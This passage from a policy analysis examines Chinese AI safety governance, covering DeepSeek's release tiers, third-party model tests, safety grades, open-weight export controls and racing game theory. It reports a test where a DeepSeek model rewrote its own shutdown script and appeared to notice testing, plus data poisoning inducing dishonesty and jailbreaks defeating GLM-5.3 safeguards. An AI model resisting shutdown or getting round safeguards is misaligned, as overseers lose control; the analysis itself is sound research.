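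The frameworks may also substitute for law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The rules on companion-like AI show that the CAC will still legislate when a problem worries it enough. If it were as worried about loss of control, it would probably have published at least a draft rule by now, two years after version 1.0 described the danger.

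### The missing AI law

Regulators now lack power over unreleased models, but a general AI law could give it to them. The State Council announced plans for such a law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and by the end of 2025 *AI Safety in China* concluded that the law was not an urgent priority.

Officials have sounded keener on an AI law in 2026. The State Council's plan for the year called for faster work on legislation for AI's "healthy development", according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader law. In early November the NDRC, the planning agency, promised faster progress on a basic, comprehensive AI law, Caixin reported. The NDRC's support is useful, because one might have expected an agency responsible for growth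 to resist. But the government has been promising a law for more than three years. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

Scholars have published their own draft AI laws. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models (the general models on which companies build other products) and require licences for high-risk activities. It would also make providers assess risks before and during deployment. A rival draft from the China University of Political Science and Law would regulate according to risk and govern advanced systems more closely. Licensing could be the most important of these ideas if it covered training and internal use, because developers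 would then need permission before starting the most dangerous work.

Zhou Hui, who led one of the drafting groups, rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. In his 2025 essay, he argues for a law that covers an AI system from design and training to retirement. He also wants the State Council to be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of especially dangerous AI under strict conditions. He lists this power among the steps to take after a general law has passed, so China could adopt the law and still have no legal way to halt a dangerous project. The State Council would also need to be told when those conditions had been met, and no Chinese body clearly has that job now.

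## What do Chinese developers do about dangerous capabilities?

Since no Chinese rule requires tests for dangerous capabilities, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to run them. For two years the leading companies signed pledges and published little about how they kept them. DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026 by publishing conditions for releasing models with dangerous capabilities. Tests suggest that safeguards against misuse are improving but still fail against people who try hard to get around them. It is difficult to show that a government rule caused the improvement.

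### Pledges without thresholds

Three Chinese firms have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 international summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to say what they would do if a model reached one. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

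The seventeen companies that signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments in December 2024 promised less on this point. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, red-team their models, protect their data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight, and study the risks of agents and robots. The Seoul commitments put more weight on thresholds, which matter once a test finds a dangerous capability. A company can keep a promise to red-team its model just by running the test, even if it then releases a model that explained how to grow a pathogen.

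CAICT, which works closely with the alliance, followed up by asking the signatories to report by mid-March 2025 on their safety teams and test data. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, citing the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies renewed the commitments that July with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed separate commitments on agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

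The most detailed Chinese scheme with thresholds comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published it in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. Developers may release a model that has crossed neither, with routine monitoring. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both. None of the models in the laboratory's first round of tests crossed a red line.

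A later round, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), found that contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects. The national standard's 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content concerns a different kind of contamination, but the result suggests that a limit designed for content control may be too loose for other purposes.

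The laboratory cannot make anyone use its scheme. Paul Triolo, writing for the Asia Society, found little public evidence that the laboratory has the authority to demand pre-release access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. It also trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

### DeepSeek's policy

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published frontier safety policy at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, on evidence collected up to 3 June. DeepSeek has since published one. The index did not grade Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent or MiniMax, so it is less clear whether critics were ever right to say that no leading Chinese company had published a policy. That claim also depends on who counts as a developer, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory has had its framework since 2025.

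DeepSeek's 12-page policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It sorts each unreleased model into one of three tiers for each area (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026).

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
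| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the red lines, precautions, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists three questions that DeepSeek's evaluators must answer in order: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These questions are much closer to catastrophic risk than the CAC's tests of a chatbot's answers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that if a model is intended for open release, evaluators must also test it without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own website.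 Anyone who downloads the model will run it without those filters.

The tiers have a weakness, which is that they are relative to the strongest open-weight model. Suppose that model completes a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did. A DeepSeek model that succeeds in three out of ten would be L2, and the committee would have to approve its release. If a rival then published a model that succeeds in five out of ten, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1, though it would be just as dangerous. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that its model would add little to what criminals could already download, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

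The policy may not have constrained DeepSeek yet. A week before publishing it, the company received the results of an outside test it had commissioned. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all the areas tested. If DeepSeek's own evaluators agreed, the model would be rated L1 throughout.

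It is also unclear how strict the committee would be with a stronger model. It must have at least seven members, from teams including management, product, safety and law, and it invites outsiders only when it sees a need. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will keep the teams that test models independent of the teams that release them, and will explain each release in the documentation. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numbers and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a model was approved after careful review or because approval was convenient.

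DeepSeek's tiers would also do little about a model that got out of control during training or internal use, because they cover only the release of finished models. By contrast, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development as well as deployment.

### What the tests measure

Several organisations have tested Chinese models or graded the companies, but they measured different things, and each has interests that could affect its conclusions.

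| Assessment | What it measures | American models or companies included? | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's code tests | Whether 15 models write harmful or faulty code | No | CAICT belongs to the industry ministry and doesn't say which model got which result |
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Yes | Concordia AI advises AI companies and works with a state-backed laboratory |
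| Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek | The same, plus manipulation | Yes, one OpenAI model | DeepSeek commissioned the test |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Kimi | Mostly ability, including hacking | Yes, but with safeguards off in the hacking tests of Kimi K3 | CAISI belongs to a rival government |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Companies' policies, testing and openness | Yes | The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and secretive companies score badly |

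In 2025, CAICT tested two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. People without expert skills obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. If attempts were independent, somebody who tried three times would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. The models resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, and fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. The test included no American models, so its results don't indicate whether Chinese models were unusually weak. But CAICT, a state institution, did find a serious problem in the country's leading models and publish it, though it didn't single out any company.

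Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including American ones, and gives each a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported in 2025 that the highest index had risen over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices although they were among the most capable, so safeguards evidently lower the index. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, the index for cyberattacks first rose and then fell.

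The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August, the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so changes in the tests might explain part of the increase. The difference between the trends in misuse and loss of control is more informative. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, but nobody yet has an equally simple remedy for a model that resists being shut down.

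In the DeepSeek test, for example, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without external guardrails, and in 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that models often seemed to notice they were being tested, particularly in this test, so the figures may not predict behaviour in real use. The model showed little ability to copy or improve itself, which makes the behaviour less dangerous for now, but the same behaviour in a more capable successor would be more worrying.

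The same test showed that DeepSeek had made the model substantially safer than the April version. The gains were weakest against people who kept adapting their attempts to trick it. These attempts cut its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points, but they apply only when people use DeepSeek's own service.

DeepSeek did not review or change the findings, and it agreed the fee before the results were known. These are good terms for a commissioned test. But the testers could only question the model through its public interface, whereas a developer can examine its internal workings. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its categories of red lines, so it is not fully independent of the company's approach.

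CAISI's tests are less useful on this question because they mostly measured ability. The American models also ran without their safeguards, so the Kimi K3 results can't show which country's companies protect their models better.

### Chinese and American companies compared

For its index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, the Chinese researcher who has argued for slowing down to get safety right.

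| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F |
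| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities. They did better on current harms, where Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta. This is what one would expect if the companies did roughly what the rules require, since Chinese regulators check for many current harms but hardly check for dangerous capabilities. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the country's regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership. It calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

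However, the grades depend mostly on what companies publish. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Chinese grades probably understate the amount of testing. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly finished an evaluation of frontier risks, of unknown scope. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said that American companies publish such evaluations partly to help raise money. Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese companies keep theirs private because they fear losing the market's confidence.

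The American companies are an imperfect standard. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. A fairly good policy also doesn't guarantee control, since the models that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which has the second-best grade in the index. However, some American companies have since accepted delays. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that OpenAI paused the training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek has not yet publicly faced a choice about such a delay under its new policy.

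Companies under the same government can behave very differently. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65, although both are American. Meta scored only 0.44 points higher than Zhipu. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI law in the world. These results suggest that leadership, money and distance from the frontier matter at least as much as national rules.

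### Did any rule change what companies do?

The rules have clearly changed how companies handle content, since companies must test a chatbot's answers before launching it. CAICT's first results of 2026 hint that this effect is limited. In its tests, AI agents on phones and similar devices rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Chinese regulators have worked on harmful content for years, but on agents carrying out such tasks for only months. The rules may not explain the whole difference, since malicious tasks may also be harder to recognise than forbidden sentences.

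This is consistent with Graylin's impression, from the World AI Conference in July, that the leading laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance. He also found that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo was more hopeful after the same conference, where he saw the Shanghai AI Laboratory turning safety into an engineering problem, with tests throughout a model's development. The two Asia Society accounts are compatible, because Graylin was describing commercial developers and Triolo mostly research institutes. In that case, China's ability to test for dangers has grown faster than its companies' willingness to do so.

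Some companies did change in the following months. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, and Moonshot cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The same month, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. A new department is weak evidence of change by itself, because its influence depends largely on its budget and on whether it can delay a launch. DeepSeek's policy followed in December.

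No binding Chinese rule on dangerous capabilities appeared during this period, but the companies could still have been responding to the government. They may have taken Xi's speech in July and the new safety framework in September as signals, and acted without waiting for an order. Graylin adds that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which would give officials a way to influence it without a published rule. The companies may also have been reacting to the OpenAI break-in, which happened in July too, or to their own models, which were becoming capable enough at hacking to worry them. It is unclear from the timing which of these led them to act.

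DeepSeek's policy offers better evidence of whether Chinese governance influences developers. Its ethics committee is the part most likely to result from a Chinese rule, since the ethics measures of April 2026 require companies working on AI to have one. DeepSeek apparently also made the committee responsible for approving the release of weights, which no rule requires. Chinese governance appears to have influenced the policy's red lines too. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to categories from the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. If so, voluntary guidance has influenced a leading company without first becoming law.

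Other parts of the policy seem written for foreign readers. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match those in the EU's code of practice for such models. The Shanghai framework covers similar risks, so the overlap doesn't prove that DeepSeek had Europe in mind. But a company that wants European customers has an obvious reason to describe its precautions in European regulators' terms, and to commission an independent test shortly beforehand. On this evidence, Chinese rules probably explain the committee, while reputation, foreign markets and the models' growing abilities probably explain most of the rest.

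The motive for these precautions would be easier to judge if a developer with few foreign customers, and so less to gain abroad, took them too. So far the evidence covers only a few companies. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from an American security think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. Most are probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. But a criminal needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, so DeepSeek's and Moonshot's precautions will help less if another company soon releases a similar model without them.

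## Do open-weight releases undo the safety rules?

Open-weight releases undo most of the rules that apply after a launch, because those rules depend on a company that runs the model and can change it. Rules that apply before a release still work, and they matter more, since nobody can take the weights back. China has few pre-release rules. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the largest models, but companies could still publish those models almost automatically. Moonshot and Zhipu took stronger precautions this year, although no published rule required them to.

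### What changes when anyone can download a model

When a chatbot runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can fix a weakness for every user at once. A developer that has published the weights can also publish a repaired version, but anyone can keep using the old one. The CAC could order the company to take the model off its website, but that would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

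The developer also stops seeing what people do with the model. Chinese rules require chatbot providers to watch for illegal use, suspend repeat offenders and report them. A provider can't do any of this when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Many developers also run filters alongside a model to catch dangerous questions and answers, but these filters don't come with the weights.

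Governments keep some influence after a release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Hardware may be one. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for running Zhipu's model at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can handle. Many users would have to rent machines from companies that could refuse suspicious customers, though a criminal group with some money could buy its own.

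### Why Beijing encourages open models

China's leaders have good reasons to like open releases. Tech Policy Press notes that these releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investors and talent, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help with the chip shortage, because a company that publishes its weights can let others serve some of the users. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, adds that open models spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

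Officials know about the dangers too. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, TC260 warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair all the copies at once. It also criticises closed models, because the developer alone designs their safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users can't adjust them. TC260 therefore treats openness as a trade-off, and its framework sets no capability level above which a company should keep its weights private.

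The government may still restrict open-weight releases. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Commerce Ministry began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open models, which would treat some more strictly than others.

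### What the October export controls cover

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the ministry adopts the new list, companies must register before they export any of these technologies. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restricted technologies include models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

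A ministry spokesperson explained how the controls would apply to different ways of taking AI abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Has already published the technology | No controls |
| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model locally for a foreign customer | Export licence needed |
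| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or their own software | No controls |
| Exports AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Exports AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Banned |

The controls cover weights but would hardly restrict open releases. A company would need permission to install an unpublished model for one bank in Singapore, but would automatically get a licence to publish the same model for anyone in the world, including criminals. That would be backwards if the only aim were to prevent misuse. The rules make more sense as industrial policy, since they keep the benefits of openness and let officials monitor private transfers of technology.

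The interim registration doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle either. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account affiliated with state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Concordia AI wrote that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) agrees, but adds that Beijing has made clear it could stop the releases if it wanted to.

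The ban on malicious code technology could be the most important part for safety. It clearly covers a specialised tool for making computer viruses. If officials decided that it also covered a general model that can make them, an automatic licence presumably wouldn't help, because a company can't get a licence for a banned export. The ministry has said nothing to suggest that it plans to read the ban so broadly.

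The spokesperson gave safety as a reason for the controls, warning that non-state groups or malicious organisations could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said that the AI controls should help keep AI under human control, and that China wanted to work with other countries on the risk of losing control of it (失控). Both remarks echo Xi's speech in July, so they are little evidence that the ministry has its own concern about loss of control. The warning about attacks is more specific, and the ministry also proposed an export ban on certain technologies for working with pathogens. Concern about misuse therefore seems to have influenced the list more than concern about loss of control.

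A size limit is also a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 is almost certainly below the limit of 2 trillion parameters, because a model that large would have less than one bit per parameter in GLM-5.3's 217 gigabytes. Yet American government testers considered it the best open-weight model at hacking when they assessed it in September. Maier reports that Moonshot places its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the "3-trillion class", so the limit covers that model, although Moonshot had deliberately made it worse at hacking.

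### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It had removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks. According to Internetua's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without making it worse at ordinary programming.

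On Moonshot's own hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the company's precautions to limit its hacking skills. The publicly released model therefore failed about twice as often. But it was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The precautions prevented only 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth.

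For an open model, removing hazardous data from the training set is a better precaution than training the model to refuse, because others can remove the refusals. Anyone who wants the missing skills has to teach them to the model, which takes suitable data, computing power and some expertise. That would stop many petty criminals but not a well-funded group.

The test scores came from Moonshot, and outsiders couldn't check them until the weights were public, when it was too late to change the decision. Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking. This goal has the same weakness as DeepSeek's tiers, because each release by a less careful company lets everyone else release more.

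It is hard to say how much the government influenced Moonshot's decision. The export proposal came out eight days before the announcement, too late to have prompted changes to the training data. However, the Commerce Ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what was coming. Moonshot may also have worried about its reputation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fear of AI-powered attacks. No rule prevents Moonshot from leaving the hacking data in its next model's training set.

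### Zhipu waits two weeks

Zhipu presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to Zhipu's figures, reported by KIberblick, the score for finding flaws rose from 77.2 for the previous model to 84.5. The score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can use flaws in an attack, rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

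At first, Zhipu let only trusted partners use GLM-5.3. Zhipu worked with universities and Chinese security companies and found 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026)). It published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying an open release.

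Two weeks gives defenders very little time. More than 1,000 of the vulnerabilities were medium or high severity. If Zhipu had reported them all on the day it presented the model, software companies would have needed to fix more than 70 a day to finish before the release, and users would still have had to install the fixes. When Anthropic developed a model with similar skills, Claude Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected defenders, who found over 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months passed before Anthropic's researchers wrote that comparable models had reached attackers.

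The protections Zhipu added are also less useful than they sound, because most of them don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists training to reject malicious tasks, which is part of the weights, and screening of risky requests and monitoring of the model's work, which are not.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and gains when open ones look dangerous, so independent tests would be more convincing. The comparison is still informative, although part of the difference probably comes from how the companies release their models, because Anthropic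 can add protections around its models that no company can attach to a download.

Zhipu's licence requires a security review in one case, when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to others as a service. This might make a large cloud company more careful, but a ransomware gang is unlikely to earn that much and has no reason to obey a licence anyway.

Zhipu's delay shows that a leading Chinese company can hold back a finished model for safety reasons and say so publicly. But Zhipu alone decided how long to wait and what result would be good enough. It released the weights even though its own tests showed a large increase in dangerous skills, and it is unclear what result would have made it keep them private.

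### What harm have open models done?

Most of the evidence concerns what attackers could do with open models rather than what they have done. TC260 warns that AI has greatly lowered the skill needed for a cyberattack, because people can request one in ordinary language. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards give malicious actors significantly more hacking ability. But they tested the safeguards in simulations, which don't measure how many criminals use the model or how much damage they do.

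An increase in ordinary hacking would be serious for a company that loses its data, but it would fall far short of the deaths or lasting damage that count as a catastrophe. Hacking tests also don't measure whether open models help people make biological weapons.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that open releases are safe. Even if models like GLM-5.3 had a 10% chance per year of causing one, which would be an enormous risk, there would be about a 97% chance of no catastrophe in the first three months.

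### Publish or withhold?

Supporters of open models argue that researchers who have the weights can study what happens inside a model, which they can't do through a public interface. Open weights also help people defending against attacks, especially those who can't afford the best closed models or who find, as Hugging Face's engineers did in July, that the safeguards on closed models hinder their work. Open weights also spread power more widely. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the US government, the Chinese government or the developer wants it to stop.

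The main argument for withholding the most capable models is that a release can't be undone, whereas a company that waits can still publish later. Waiting is most valuable when nobody can test a model reliably, as is the case today. Releasing a model too early would also do more damage in fields such as biology, where defenders have no quick repair.

Withholding the weights would preserve some of the benefits of openness. A developer could still let selected researchers inspect them, and Zhipu's partners found thousands of flaws before the public release. The argument about power is much harder to answer, because somebody has to choose the researchers and partners. A laboratory in Nairobi might reasonably doubt that a Chinese or American company would choose it.

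A sensible compromise would be to keep publishing most models but delay those that set a new record for dangerous skills until defenders have had time to prepare. This would require a limit based on what a model can do, rather than on its number of parameters. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide when the delay ends.

### Why one decision could affect every country

A Chinese rule about releasing weights would immediately affect people worldwide because so many developers build on Chinese models, whereas most safety rules protect people in the country that makes them. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security, and developers have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. If a developer removed hacking data before training a model, most modified versions would also lack the hacking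 skills that data teaches, unless somebody trained them back in. Modified versions could also inherit a hidden flaw from the original model.

If China stopped all open releases tomorrow, the effect on dangerous capabilities would be limited, because existing models would remain available and developers elsewhere would keep publishing new ones. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a complete stop would delay the spread of new capabilities by roughly that long, about six times as long as Zhipu's delay. Much of the burden would fall on the start-ups and research institutions that depend on cheap Chinese models.

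Selective rules would be less of a burden than blanket ones. The Commerce Ministry already requires exporters of the listed technologies to register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Its announcement doesn't mention tests for dangerous capabilities. If the ministry required test results before issuing an automatic licence, and refused the licence when the results showed the model was too dangerous, China would have a check on its largest models before release. People in countries with no AI regulator would benefit too.

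## Does rivalry with the United States cancel the effect of Chinese caution?

Rivalry threatens some kinds of caution much more than others. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to criminals by removing hacking data from it, whatever American companies were doing. A long delay before a release or a pause in training is harder to sustain, because a government that expects its rival to race may decide that the risk of falling behind is too great. Chinese caution could spread to the United States if Americans race mainly because they think China is racing, but not if they would race anyway.

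### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the racing argument as a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Cutting precautions therefore makes a team more likely to win but makes winning worth less.

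The result also depends on the teams' enmity (e), which is how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows its own skill or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety. μ is the range of skill among the teams, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives some results when μ is 1.

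| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nobody's skill | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nobody's skill | 80% |
| 2 | 0.75 | Nobody's skill | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | Everybody's skill | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowing how skilled the other teams are. When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

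A slowdown in China would give the leading American developer little extra time for precautions, because its closest rivals are other American developers. If a Chinese company were in second place and slowed down, the leader would have more time and could be safer, even if the two countries didn't trust each other.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that a race can be strong even without a foreign rival. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to making AI more capable would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, the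 others slow down only partly. The 18 months and the 75% come from a hypothetical scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

Americans have no such common rule. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, Gan doesn't expect it to slow them down.

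### A game with two players

A small example shows when Chinese caution could change American behaviour. Suppose each government chooses between caution and racing. The numbers are invented and measure how good the outcome is for each government.

| | China is cautious | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America is cautious** | 4 each | America 0, China 3 |
| **America races** | America 3, China 0 | 2 each |

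If the US government thinks China will be cautious with probability p, the expected value of caution to it is 4p. The expected value of racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Caution is the better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above two-thirds. Both governments would prefer to be cautious together, but neither wants to be the only cautious one, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma.

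If racing against a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could dominate the loser, the expected value of racing would be 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government races whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither raced.

| Chance that China is cautious | Value of caution | Value of racing if winning alone pays 3 | Value of racing if winning alone pays 5 |
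|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the trust dilemma, visible Chinese rules could change American behaviour, but only if they convinced the United States that China was more than two-thirds likely to be cautious. Raising its estimate of that likelihood from 50% to 80% would make caution the better choice for the United States, but raising it from 20% to 50% would not. In the prisoner's dilemma, caution would not be the better choice even if the United States were certain that China would be cautious.

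By the same reasoning, if Chinese officials think Washington is only 20% likely to be cautious, they have a reason to drop any precaution that slows their own companies down. American racing could therefore cancel Chinese caution even if China's leaders fear a catastrophe.

Fear of a catastrophe can also reduce how much each side needs to trust the other before choosing caution. If both governments came to value mutual racing at 1 instead of 2, caution would be the better choice for each once the other was more than 50% likely to be cautious. A frightening accident or test result could therefore matter as much as a new rule.

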